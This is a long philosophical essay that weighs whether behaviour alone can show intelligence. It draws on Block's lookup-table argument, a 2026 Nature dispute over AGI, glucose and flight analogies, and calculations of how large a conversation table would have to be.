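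Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligence". People normally judge intelligence by performance, so anyone who adds a condition about inner workings seems to be talking about something else. Block answers with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, plays the second grandmaster's reply on the first board, and continues this way. (The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that this really happened.) People who took Jones for a genius will change their minds when they find out how he did it, without redefining "genius".

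This is a good answer to the charge of redefinition, but it gives less support to the verdict that the lookup table is unintelligent. Jones is discredited because his moves are somebody else's. But Block says in a footnote that an identical conversation machine produced by a cosmic accident, without programmers, would be just as unintelligent. The objection to the machine must then be that its processing is too simple, and the story about Jones does not show that simple processing is incompatible with intelligence.

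Critics can also object to the time limit. The programmers have to know in advance how long the test will last, so an examiner who ended it at a random moment might catch the machine out. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. A critic can reply that only death, boredom and limited memory would stop a person, whereas the machine lacks the capacity to go on even in principle. Block agrees, and points out that the critic is now separating a person's language mechanisms from her memory and motivation, which means talking about what happens inside her. He adds that even an endless test would not be enough, because programmers who never saw the conversation could go on lengthening the tapes for ever.

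That is enough to refute a strict behaviourist. But for anyone who already accepts that mechanisms matter, Block has conceded a real difference. A person could in principle go on to new cases, as the procedure for long multiplication can, whereas a table would need new entries. The examiner cannot use this difference to tell them apart just by making her test longer, because for every finite test there is a table long enough to pass it.

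### Does the table have to be unintelligent?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives two ways to resist Block's conclusion. One is to deny that his machine is logically possible, which is difficult because he describes it without any obvious contradiction. The other is to say that the machine would be intelligent. The entry discusses "Blockhead", a version with a human-looking body, and suggests that something that processes information and behaves so well might deserve to count as intelligent to some degree, however inefficient it is.

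McDermott has a more interesting argument for the same possibility. He objects to having writers compose every reply, because they would have to imagine Aunt Bertha's side of every conversation, and the table would then record their thoughts. He instead imagines that cognitive scientists have written a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure then "optimises" this program by replacing calculation with stored results until only a table is left. McDermott argues that we should attribute to the optimised program whatever mental states we would attribute to the original. He thinks critics have looked at the trivial routine that searches the table when they should have considered the table as a whole.

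This makes the table harder to dismiss, but a series of changes can remove a property even if no single change seems to, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. The optimised program also does most of its work before the conversation starts. To fill in the table, the procedure has to work out what the model would say after every possible history. After that, a conversation needs only a few dozen searches. If any thinking happened, it seems more natural to say that it happened while the procedure was filling in the table.

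In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Ben-Yami accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He thinks the example supports a version of behaviourism, and cites Wittgenstein's idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there might be chaos inside.

Ben-Yami's objection has some force against the machine as Block first describes it, which can type but cannot, for example, fetch the book it is discussing. Block answers by turning the machine into a robot. An intelligent being could have eyes like film cameras, which send its brain a series of grids of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such grids, so programmers could in principle list every sequence of them, just as they listed every conversation. If the robot then matches a person on every possible input, the two would do the same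 things. To maintain the objection, Ben-Yami would need a richer notion of behaviour, on which uttering a stored sentence and composing the same sentence are different acts. It is hard to see how anyone could apply that notion without asking where the sentence came from.

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends Dummett's side of the argument by imagining a surgeon who replaces a person's brain with radio links to a computer that runs an enormous set of spreadsheets. The computer finds the current pattern of sensory signals in the first column of a sheet, sends the muscles the signals given in the second, and opens the sheet whose number appears in the third. The body behaves exactly as it did before. Most philosophers who define mental states by their causal roles would deny that the spreadsheets have a mind, because the internal organisation is wrong. Pelczar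 argues that the spreadsheets would have the same beliefs and thoughts as the original brain, because having a belief is a matter of how the signals leaving the brain depend on the signals that have entered it. The third column also shows that a memory needs little machinery, since the number of the current sheet can stand for everything that has happened so far.

If Dummett and Pelczar are right, an examiner who knew a system's complete behaviour would be very well placed to say whether it thinks. But she still could not tell whether it was a brain or a set of spreadsheets, or how many separate mechanisms it contained.

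### A possible twin and a likely one

The construction proves only that a behavioural twin is logically possible. That is enough for Block, because a single conceivable exception defeats a definition. But a conceivable alternative is not enough reason to doubt that an actual system is intelligent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several claims that people run together. Passing Turing's test might guarantee intelligence as a matter of logic, which is the claim Block attacks. It might guarantee intelligence given the laws of physics and everything else we know about the world. Or it might only make intelligence more probable, and more so with longer tests and more expert judges. The entry argues that physics rules out the giant lookup table, but not every other way of merely simulating intelligence.

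Probability theory shows what a test can and cannot do here. Let A and B be two hypotheses about a system's mechanism. Then

P(A | results) / P(B | results) = P(A) / P(B) × P(results | A) / P(results | B)

After a test, the odds that a system is a reasoner rather than a store of answers equal the odds before the test multiplied by a ratio. The ratio is the probability of the results if the system is a reasoner, divided by their probability if it is a store. Suppose the reasoner would get 90% of new questions right and the store covers 60% of them. If the system answers twenty questions in a row correctly, the ratio is (0.9 / 0.6)²⁰, or about 3,300, which is strong evidence against the store. But if the store would give the same answers as the reasoner to every question, the results are equally probable either way, and the ratio stays at 1 however many questions the system answers.

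Behaviour can rule out many possible mechanisms, including any realistically sized store of answers that has gaps. It cannot change the relative odds of mechanisms that behave identically. Those odds depend entirely on other knowledge, such as how each mechanism could have been built. A complete lookup table is extremely unlikely on these grounds. A collection of specialists is not obviously unlikely, since engineers already build such collections and a specialist that computes its answers need not be large. Good performance on a wide range of new questions, combined with common sense about what can exist, is therefore strong evidence against pure retrieval but much weaker evidence for a single mechanism.

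### The dispute in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) relied on this kind of inference in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment published in *Nature* in February. They conclude that, by reasonable standards, it does. According to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that we judge other people's understanding by their conversation and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and that we should treat machines in the same way. Johnson, in the University of California's account of the Comment, describes three levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level work in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his colleagues held that the leading models had reached the first two.

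This is reasonable as a claim about what is probable. Some of their replies to critics are more vulnerable to Block's example, including the claim that a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Block's machine could answer questions of that kind for an hour because its programmers had already thought about them, yet it would contain only sentences.

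The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related objection in the discussion at Daily Nous. He wrote that a large enough lookup table could do any task that involves typing, but nobody would call it intelligent. He also argued that treating people and machines differently isn't biased. When a person answers well, we already know that she has a human brain and, if we have checked, no phone with her. We attribute intelligence to her because we think she is doing something similar to what we do. Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that something grew on a tree, but a shopper who knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations would be right to want more evidence.

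Maudlin is talking about the formula's odds before the test, and he is right that knowing how a system came about should affect them. For language models, that knowledge is mixed evidence. Developers train them on huge quantities of text, so retrieval is a serious possibility for any question whose answer has appeared in print. But nobody wrote the models' replies one by one, as Block's programmers did. Maudlin went on to say that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Block's table shows that an unintelligent system can produce good outputs, but it doesn't show whether language models are unintelligent.

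In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus criticise Chen and his colleagues for treating behaviour as decisive and neglecting the processes behind it. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, and could then do the same with new ones, though nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason flexibly. They also describe a comparison in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

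These examples show that a narrow test can mislead, which is a weaker point than the one about mechanisms. A wider test would quickly reveal the pigeons' limits, and the models' own answers showed their overconfidence. A difference in behaviour also doesn't always indicate an inferior process. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a blog discussion of the Comment, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He says this is because judges often leave political or practical reasons out of their written opinions, so the models never see them. Another contributor reasonably replied that this sounds like ignorance, not a lack of intelligence.

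Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to the original meaning of artificial general intelligence, citing Legg and Hutter's definition as an example. That definition leaves out mechanisms, so it is an awkward choice for critics who want more attention paid to them.

Part of their case depended on what models could not do in early 2026. They wrote that models struggled with long chains of reasoning, did not generalise reliably to new situations and relied heavily on people to set up and correct their work. They also played down the models' solutions to some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that these mostly recombined existing techniques. OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra helped prove a new result about gaps between prime numbers and scored almost perfectly on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments.

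The test score counts against the view that models cannot handle new situations. The proof is weaker evidence, since it may also combine existing techniques. Neither result shows whether a model has one general capacity or many specialised ones, because a system built from specialised parts could have produced the same outputs.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter that *Nature* published in April, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and machines altogether. He argues that intelligence is the best available explanation for human behaviour because we do not fully know how human minds produce it. But engineers built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of next-word prediction. In his view, this principle already explains what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a fuller statement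 in Italian, he grants that it is often hard to retrace the steps behind a particular output, but says that this makes the models complex but not mysterious.

No machine could meet his standard of proof. He asks for evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour, but a complete account of any physical system's mechanism would explain all its behaviour. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists gave such an account of the brain.

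He also overestimates how much engineers know. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the Comment, told Johnson that researchers have built very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Next-word prediction no longer fully describes the training, because developers now also reward models for working their way to correct answers, as a contributor to Leiter Reports points out. Where the description is accurate, it identifies the task but not the method. A single general process, a collection of specialists or, for texts of limited length, a lookup table could each predict the next word.

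## Glucose without photosynthesis, flight without feathers

Knowing what a system achieves often doesn't tell us how it does so, and chemistry and aviation show this more plainly than language models do. Chemists can make glucose, the sugar that leaves produce by photosynthesis, without photosynthesis. Aeroplanes fly without being built like birds. Both examples suggest that a machine might be intelligent without working as a brain does. They are good examples, but the science behind them is more complicated than it first looks, in ways that matter.

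### One sugar, several routes

Glucose is a molecule with six carbon atoms, twelve hydrogen atoms and six oxygen atoms in a particular arrangement. (Fructose has the same atoms in a different arrangement.) Anything with this structure is glucose, wherever it came from. Photosynthesis is something that happens. A plant absorbs light, uses the energy to split water, and builds sugar from carbon dioxide. The overall reaction is:

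6 CO₂ + 6 H₂O + light → C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6 O₂

There are other ways to get glucose. Factories take maize starch, long chains of glucose units that the plant made through photosynthesis, and break the chains with enzymes that add a molecule of water at each link. Emil Fischer made glucose in a laboratory in 1890, starting from glycerol. The liver can break down glycogen, its own store of linked glucose units, or build new glucose from smaller molecules such as lactate. None of these processes is photosynthesis, because none uses light to turn carbon dioxide into sugar.

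"Glucose" therefore names a product, and "photosynthesis" names a process. A leaf in dim light may use up sugar as fast as it makes it, but it is still photosynthesising.

The liver's two routes to glucose are rather like retrieving an answer and computing one. A chemist could not tell from molecular structure alone which route had supplied the glucose in a blood sample.

### What a closer look at the sugar can reveal

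Chemists can measure more than structure, however. About 1% of carbon atoms are carbon-13, which is slightly heavier than the usual carbon-12. The standard way to report the proportion in a sample is as a deviation from a reference material, in parts per thousand:

δ¹³C = (R_sample / R_reference − 1) × 1000

R is the number of carbon-13 atoms divided by the number of carbon-12 atoms. Wheat, rice and sugar beet capture carbon dioxide with an enzyme that reacts faster with the lighter carbon, and their sugars typically have a value of about −27. Maize and sugar cane first capture it with a different enzyme, which reacts with both at nearly the same rate, and their sugars typically have a value of about −12. Beet sugar therefore has roughly 10,880 carbon-13 atoms per million carbon-12 atoms, while cane sugar has roughly 11,050. The difference is easy to measure in a spoonful of sugar but can't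 be detected from a single molecule.

Food inspectors use this to catch honey diluted with maize syrup. If the pure honey measures −25.5 and the syrup −10, a jar measuring −22.4 is about one-fifth syrup. But syrup from rice or beet would pass the test, because its carbon looks like that of most honey. The test also reveals little about what happened after the plant captured the carbon, since factory glucose from maize starch has much the same value as sugar from the maize plant itself.

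Finding out whether a liver has been building new glucose or breaking down stored glycogen takes an intervention. In 1996 Bernard Landau and colleagues had fasting volunteers drink water that contained deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When the liver builds new glucose, deuterium from the body's water ends up on the fifth carbon atom, which does not happen when the liver breaks down glycogen. New glucose made up about half of the liver's glucose output after 14 hours without food and over 90% after 42 hours.

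Answers can also carry traces of how they were produced, such as how long they took, which errors come with them, and how they change when the question changes. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) discusses Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still predicts them well when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, so it evidently does not rely on the meaning of the instructions the way the people did. Like the deuterium, the altered instructions revealed something about the process that the ordinary output did not.

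This kind of evidence has the same limits as the honey test. It can distinguish two processes only if they leave different traces and someone already knows which process leaves which. A forger who could adjust the isotopes would fool the chemist, as Block's conversation machine would an examiner if it stored the right delays with its replies.

### What birds and planes share

The upward force on a wing is

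L = ½ × ρ × v² × S × C_L

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed of the air over the wing, S the wing's area, and C_L the lift coefficient, a number that depends mainly on the wing's shape and tilt. In level flight the lift equals the weight, so one can work out the coefficient that a flyer needs. The figures below are round ones.

| | Wandering albatross | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 9 kg | 300,000 kg |
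| Wing area | 0.6 m² | 510 m² |
| Air density | 1.2 kg/m³ | 0.36 kg/m³ |
| Speed | 17 m/s | 250 m/s |
| Lift coefficient | about 0.8 | about 0.5 |

The plane is more than 30,000 times as heavy, yet the coefficients are close. Both can also stall. Tilting a wing more steeply increases its lift up to a certain angle, often about 15 degrees. Beyond that angle the wing stalls, meaning the air no longer follows its upper surface and the lift drops.

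Birds and airliners differ in many ways. A bird gets lift and thrust from flapping its wings, whereas an airliner gets lift from fixed wings and thrust from engines. A hummingbird can hover because it sweeps its wings back and forth about 50 times a second, which keeps air moving over them while its body stays still. A pigeon lands on a branch by deliberately stalling, but an airliner that stalled just above the ground would probably crash. The airliner cruises at about 900 kilometres an hour, roughly eight times the top speed of a common swift in level flight. Yet in 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit flew about 13,500 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania without landing, fuelled only by its own fat. Birds get tired, unlike planes, but they can regrow lost feathers, whereas a crack in a plane's wing does not heal.

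Birds and planes are built differently, but both fly, and much of the same physics explains how. *The Physics of Intelligence* proposes a science of intelligence on this model. It would be no more about neurotransmitters or silicon than the physics of flight is about feathers or aluminium, though materials would still limit what a system could do.

A shared function does not guarantee shared physics, though. An airship stays up at any speed because it weighs less than the air it displaces. *brains planes blimps and algorithms* uses the contrast with birds and planes to argue that AI resembles the brain as planes resemble birds, and that calling AI a mere algorithm is like classing planes with blimps. Whether the analogy holds depends on what is inside the AI systems. Someone who knew only that a thing flies could not tell which kind of physics kept it up, but watching it slow down would help,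 since an airship that stops stays in the air.

### The Wright brothers as an argument

AI researchers have long used artificial flight to explain their goal. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, write that artificial flight succeeded when inventors stopped imitating birds and began to study aerodynamics, and joke that nobody tries to build a machine that could fool pigeons. Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes used the comparison in *On Computational Wings* (1998) to argue that AI should give up the Turing test as its goal, because imitating people is as unnecessary as imitating birds.

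That argument is persuasive about goals, but it somewhat understates how much the Wright brothers learned from birds. They watched birds closely, and Wilbur got the idea of steering by twisting the wings from the way birds turn. When their 1901 glider produced far less lift than the published tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 model wings. They also concluded that a constant in the accepted lift formula, 0.005, should be about 0.0033. They had given up copying the bird's construction but were still trying to understand what kept it up. Similarly, *general intelligence* recommends that anyone building a first flying machine ask how birds stay up at all, not why one pigeon outflies another.

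*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) cites Russell and Norvig's plane for a different purpose. It argues that a plane cannot explain a bird because their mechanisms are so different, and that most AI systems cannot explain human thought for the same reason. This is a sensible warning against drawing conclusions about human psychology from a language model, but the argument goes too far even for planes. The equation that describes a plane's wing also helps explain why a gliding albatross stays up and why it cannot glide very slowly.

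*What is intelligence?* (John Vastola, 2025) reports a recent version of the flight analogy from a talk by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. The Wrights never needed an exact definition of flying, and people could see that their machines were improving. In the same way, people can see that AI models are improving without first defining intelligence. Vastola agrees, and adds that it doesn't matter that hummingbirds are still more agile and efficient than planes.

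Sohl-Dickstein is right that improvement can be obvious without a definition, but performance alone could have misled an observer of flight in 1903. In 1901 Alberto Santos-Dumont had flown an airship around the Eiffel Tower and back, about 11 kilometres in half an hour. The Wrights' longest flight in December 1903 covered 260 metres. Anyone comparing distances would have favoured the airship. To see why the plane had more room to improve, one had to know how each machine stayed up. Lift from a wing grows with the square of speed. An airship carrying the weight of a 747 would need nearly 300,000 cubic metres of helium and would have to push that volume through the air.

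### Searle's milk and sugar

The philosopher John Searle used photosynthesis to argue that a computer program could never be enough for a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines sitting in a room with a rulebook in English for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a fluent speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, work outdoors and still not understand Chinese.

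He then points out that no one expects to get milk or sugar from a computer simulation of lactation or photosynthesis, and asks why anyone should expect understanding from a simulation of understanding. In his view, mental states depend on the brain's particular biology as much as milk depends on the biology of lactation. He allows that other materials might have the same powers as neurons, and compares this to the open question of whether something without chlorophyll's chemistry could carry out photosynthesis.

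Searle's example contrasts with Fischer's laboratory work. Fischer made real glucose by an unusual route, whereas a simulated leaf makes none. Machine intelligence could resemble either case, since a simulated storm makes nobody wet but a simulated pocket calculator gives real sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Chinese room adds the artificial heart, which seems to be a working heart in a different material rather than just an imitation. It also reports David Chalmers's suggestion that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on organisation, not material.

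A machine can really solve problems, just as a calculator can really add. Chess programs win actual games, and a proof found by a machine is still a proof. Searle accepts something close to this when he writes that his adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality". Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief about rain is about rain. His argument therefore does not show that a machine could lack general intelligence, if that means the ability to solve, and learn to solve, many kinds of problems. It also does not help decide whether general intelligence is one mechanism or many, because he would deny that any program understands, however it was arranged.

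According to the same entry, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn complained that Searle treats intentionality as a substance that the brain secretes. The complaint is fair, because one can check whether a process has made milk or sugar, but Searle offers no such check for understanding.

### Dennett on speed

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, agrees with Searle that the brain's causal powers matter but disagrees about which ones. For Dennett the important power is control, the ability to guide a body through the world by seeing, deciding, talking and acting in time. He imagines two machines running the same program, one of them made of beer cans and string and about a million times slower than the other. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could keep a body safe, and Dennett thinks this could justify calling only the fast one a mind.

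This makes the mechanism important again, for practical reasons. A flat, two-dimensional brain is possible in principle, because signals could take turns at crossings like cars at traffic lights, but it would be too slow to be much use. Dennett thought that computers doing one step at a time would also be too slow. He also considered whether neurons compute with their individual molecules, in which case perhaps only living tissue could keep up. He thought this unlikely, but would still bet a considerable sum that anything with the real-time cleverness of C3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, would have an organic brain in control. Language models now hold conversations at human speed on silicon chips, which makes the bet look worse, although conversation doesn't cover C3PO's other abilities, such as walking.

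Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that extreme slowness does not stop a system from thinking. He may well be right, but solving a problem often requires solving it in time. A driver who works out how to avoid a lorry, but does so ten minutes late, has not solved the problem. When a task has a deadline, some mechanisms that could do it in principle are too slow.

Searle allows that a silicon device might control behaviour exactly as a brain does and still lack a mind. Dennett's strongest objection is to ask what observation could reveal the lack, since by "behaviour" he means everything observers could detect, including events inside the body. Two samples of sugar with different histories may at least be distinguishable by their isotopes. The Stanford entry raises a related difficulty, which is that natural selection could not have favoured real understanding if it never affected what an animal did.

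### Is "intelligence" a product word?

There are good practical reasons to judge intelligence by its results. A correct diagnosis helps a patient however a system found it, just as a muscle can use glucose from any source. Mechanisms are also hard to observe. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI" framework defined artificial general intelligence by "capabilities rather than processes" because researchers knew so little about the processes. They were willing to change the definition if better inspection methods made processes measurable. A later Google framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), sets out aspects of human cognition that a general system should match. Vastola goes further and says that a book containing the best response to every situation would obviously be intelligent. He then defines intelligence as the ability to achieve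 complex goals under constraints, partly because such a book could never exist.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects that a very large collection of narrow capabilities could nearly satisfy a definition based on a list of tasks without serving the definition's purpose. This objection is serious if the purpose was to identify a single general process, but not if it was to say which jobs a system can do, since the collection meets that purpose.

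On the other side, Chollet calls skill "merely the crystallized output of the process of intelligence". Richardson and colleagues hold that intelligence is the process of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of it. Their best evidence comes from schools. In one experiment, students with unrestricted access to an AI tool solved more maths practice problems, but once they lost the tool they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it, so their practice results were a poor guide to what they could do alone.

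This is a strong reason not to judge a capacity from a few results. But the researchers found the difference by setting another test, so someone who defines intelligence by results could accept the finding and ask for a wider range of results. Showing that the process itself matters would require two systems whose results never differed, and it is much less obvious that only one of those would be intelligent.

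A process definition must also say which process counts. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) defines mimicry as producing the visible signs of a capacity without the mechanism people ordinarily think it requires. By that definition, if people had thought flight required flapping, planes would only have mimicked it. Richardson and colleagues avoid this problem by not requiring a machine to use the brain's algorithm. They look for seven broad features, such as revising after failure and tolerating uncertainty, and find versions of the same cycle in honeybee swarms and slime moulds. But under their scoring, a solver with a fuller process and a worse answer could score higher. That seems wrong for intelligence, since a mathematician who sees a proof at once is not less intelligent than one who needs a month of failed attempts. And because they score the features from the solver's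 observable steps, a single process and a well-organised collection of processes could score the same.

In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker says he had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, not a process. This seems closest to ordinary usage. A bag of glucose and a liver can both supply glucose today, but only the liver can make more from lactate. General intelligence is like the liver's ability because it includes dealing with new situations, so a stock of good answers is not enough. But it need not work in one particular way, just as a parked plane and a sleeping gull are both able to fly.

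### One wing or several parts

Glucose and flight show that different mechanisms can perform the same function. The mechanism still matters because it determines which honey frauds inspectors will miss, how long a fasting liver can keep making glucose, and whether a flying machine will fall when it slows down.

Flight is also a modest example of how one mechanism or several can do the same job. A gull's wings hold it up, push it forward and do much of the steering. A typical airliner divides that work among wings, engines, a tail and movable flaps. Both fly, so flight alone is not evidence for either arrangement, and the airliner's success does not make it more likely that a particular AI system is made of specialized parts. To find out how many parts produce an aircraft's lift and thrust, an engineer would have to disable one or open the machine and look.

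## How large a lookup table would have to be

An examiner who cannot open a machine may still know roughly how big it is, and its size alone can rule out some mechanisms. A lookup table grows with the number of possible inputs, and ordinary conversation has more possible inputs than the universe could store.

### Counting conversations

Block did the arithmetic for his own machine. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block assumed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of these also make sense, and that an hour of conversation takes about 100 sentences. The number of possible strings is then

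(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree version needs less, because only the questioner's 50 sentences multiply. That still makes about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

Block suggests that the table could be smaller if the test used Basic English, which has only 850 words. The machine would also need to do only as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a fairly small set of trees might be enough if it also had some of ELIZA's tricks. But he admits that these measures only postpone the combinatorial explosion, since the machine is meant to use memory in place of intelligence.

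Block's main reply is that logical possibility is enough to refute a definition. He adds that the machine might even be physically possible. If matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, the tapes could fit inside a head, and creatures the size of electrons could record them. Even if physics forbids this, human psychology could still be the same in a world with different physics, such as one where gravity weakened faster with distance. The machine could exist in such a world, so he concludes that "intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly" is not a law of psychology either.

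### Postponing the explosion or avoiding it

At a conference in 1978, Dennett raised a different objection to Block. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described the task of intelligence as avoiding an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work by, say, ten. One could therefore define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids the explosion, and the table would not meet that definition.

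Block answers that anyone who adopts this definition has already conceded his main point, because it refers to what happens inside the machine. He then argues that "averts" causes trouble on either reading. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, some compact version of his machine might do that in a test of reasonable length, and would count as intelligent. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not count as intelligent, because human minds may also only postpone it.

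Chess shows why the second half of the dilemma is hard to escape. The number of possible continuations multiplies with every move a player looks ahead, so both people and programs stop early and ignore most of them. The first half depends on how long a table could postpone the combinatorial explosion, which we can calculate.

### Less than a minute

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) estimates the most information the universe could store. It starts with the smallest region that could store one bit, a cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Reading anything smaller would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. At one bit per cube, a cubic metre could hold 10¹⁰⁵ bits and the whole accessible universe about 10¹⁸⁴, which Shieber generously rounds up to 10²⁰⁰.

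English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word, so the number of likely texts doubles with each character. (Twenty words come to 100 bits, and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, the same as Miller's estimate.) The possible conversations outnumber the bits in the universe after

log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 664 bits

This is between 130 and 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be only about 800 words.

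Shieber also answers Block's point about infinitely divisible matter. Work on quantum gravity implies that a region's surface area limits the information inside it, whatever the region contains. This lowers the estimate of how much information the universe can hold to about 10¹²⁰ bits. Block estimates that there are 10¹⁵ possible remarks at each turn, so the tree would need 10¹²⁰ replies to answer the eighth question.

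The size limit doesn't settle the matter by itself, because a table of answers to the questions that the examiner actually asks could be quite small. She needs evidence about the questions she did not ask. Shieber takes his method from interactive proofs, a technique in computer science in which a checker becomes convinced of something by asking unpredictable questions. Suppose a system has a general capacity to converse if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of questions. The examiner chooses k sequences at random. If the system lacks the capacity, the probability that it nevertheless does well on more than three-quarters of them is less than

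e^(−k/16)

This probability is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A system that passes such a test has almost certainly not stored its replies, because even half of the table would be impossibly large.

The questions must be random, and the system's makers must not know them beforehand. Shieber warns about the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to subjects that the developers have prepared. The transcript then looks excellent but proves nothing, and an onlooker cannot tell that the subjects were prepared. Even when nobody is cheating, real questions are not random, because people ask many of the same things. A partial table can therefore answer more of them than it could if they were random.

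Shieber's later article *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) accounts for the time needed to consult the table. A larger store holds more, but signals from its far edge take longer to arrive. Even with one bit in every smallest possible region, no table could pass a test longer than 26.9 seconds. Such a store would have a radius of about four million kilometres, and light would need the whole test to travel from the centre to the edge and back. The limit based on surface area cuts the time to 18 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds. These times vary so little because they depend on the logarithm of the storage. Doubling the store adds only one bit of conversation.

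Shieber and Block disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Shieber grants that the machine is conceivable, and he claims only to have removed one argument against Turing's test, not to have shown that whatever passes it is intelligent. Block is right about the definition, but as Shieber correctly argues, nobody testing a real machine needs to worry about a complete table.

### What a small program would have to contain

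In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats the difference between polynomial and exponential growth as philosophically important. A task of size n = 100 takes 10,000 steps if the number of steps is n², but about 10³⁰ if it is 2ⁿ.

Aaronson first uses the table against people who think that no computer could pass Turing's test even in principle. If the conversation has a limited length (he allows 10²⁰ bits), a program could pass by looking up its replies in a finite table. Someone who still thinks that computers must fail would have to claim that every successful program needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that no program can do much better than the table. Aaronson finds no compelling evidence for that claim and sees little hope of proving it.

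Aaronson also discusses a reply to Searle's Chinese room, made by several writers, that the story is persuasive because it makes us picture something as simple as a giant table. They say a compact, efficient program would be different, because to explain its small size we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. He calls this reply extremely interesting but is "reluctant to take a position" on it. The reply would mean that, of two programs with identical behaviour, one had a mind and the other did not because of their difference in size.

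His caution makes sense for consciousness, but the inference seems sound for problem-solving ability, since a small program can answer a vast number of different questions only by exploiting regularities among them. But the program's size doesn't show whether it uses one method for all subjects or a different method for each.

### Multiplying ten-digit numbers

A lookup table for multiplying any two ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ entries, because there are 10¹⁰ ways to write each number if leading zeros are allowed. A product can have twenty digits, which take about 67 bits to store, so the table would fill more than 800 million terabytes. The school method gets the same answers by multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which makes 100 single-digit products, and then adding the results in the right columns.

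| Digits in each number | Entries in a complete table | Single-digit products in the school method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 4 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 100 |
| 11 | 10²² | 121 |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ | 400 |

The school method still uses a lookup table, the one for single digits that children learn by heart. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes lookup tables as a way of using memory to reduce computation to a minimum, and at this scale it is an excellent bargain. (Neural networks that do arithmetic need not follow the school method, and some use quite different steps.)

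A single correct answer can be strong evidence that a machine is calculating rather than looking answers up. Suppose the alternative is a table of a trillion products. If the examiner picks two ten-digit numbers at random, the chance that the table contains their product is about 1 in 100 million. A machine that can multiply will almost always get it right, so one correct answer raises the odds that it is calculating by a factor of about 100 million.

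Aaronson borrows another example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can work out 43 × 37 easily, but finding the prime factors of 1,591 is much harder, although both questions concern the same fact. Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. People have a good method for multiplying but not for factoring. A lookup table could show no such difference, because sorting its entries by product would make the factors as easy to find as the product.

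### What a trillion parameters can hold

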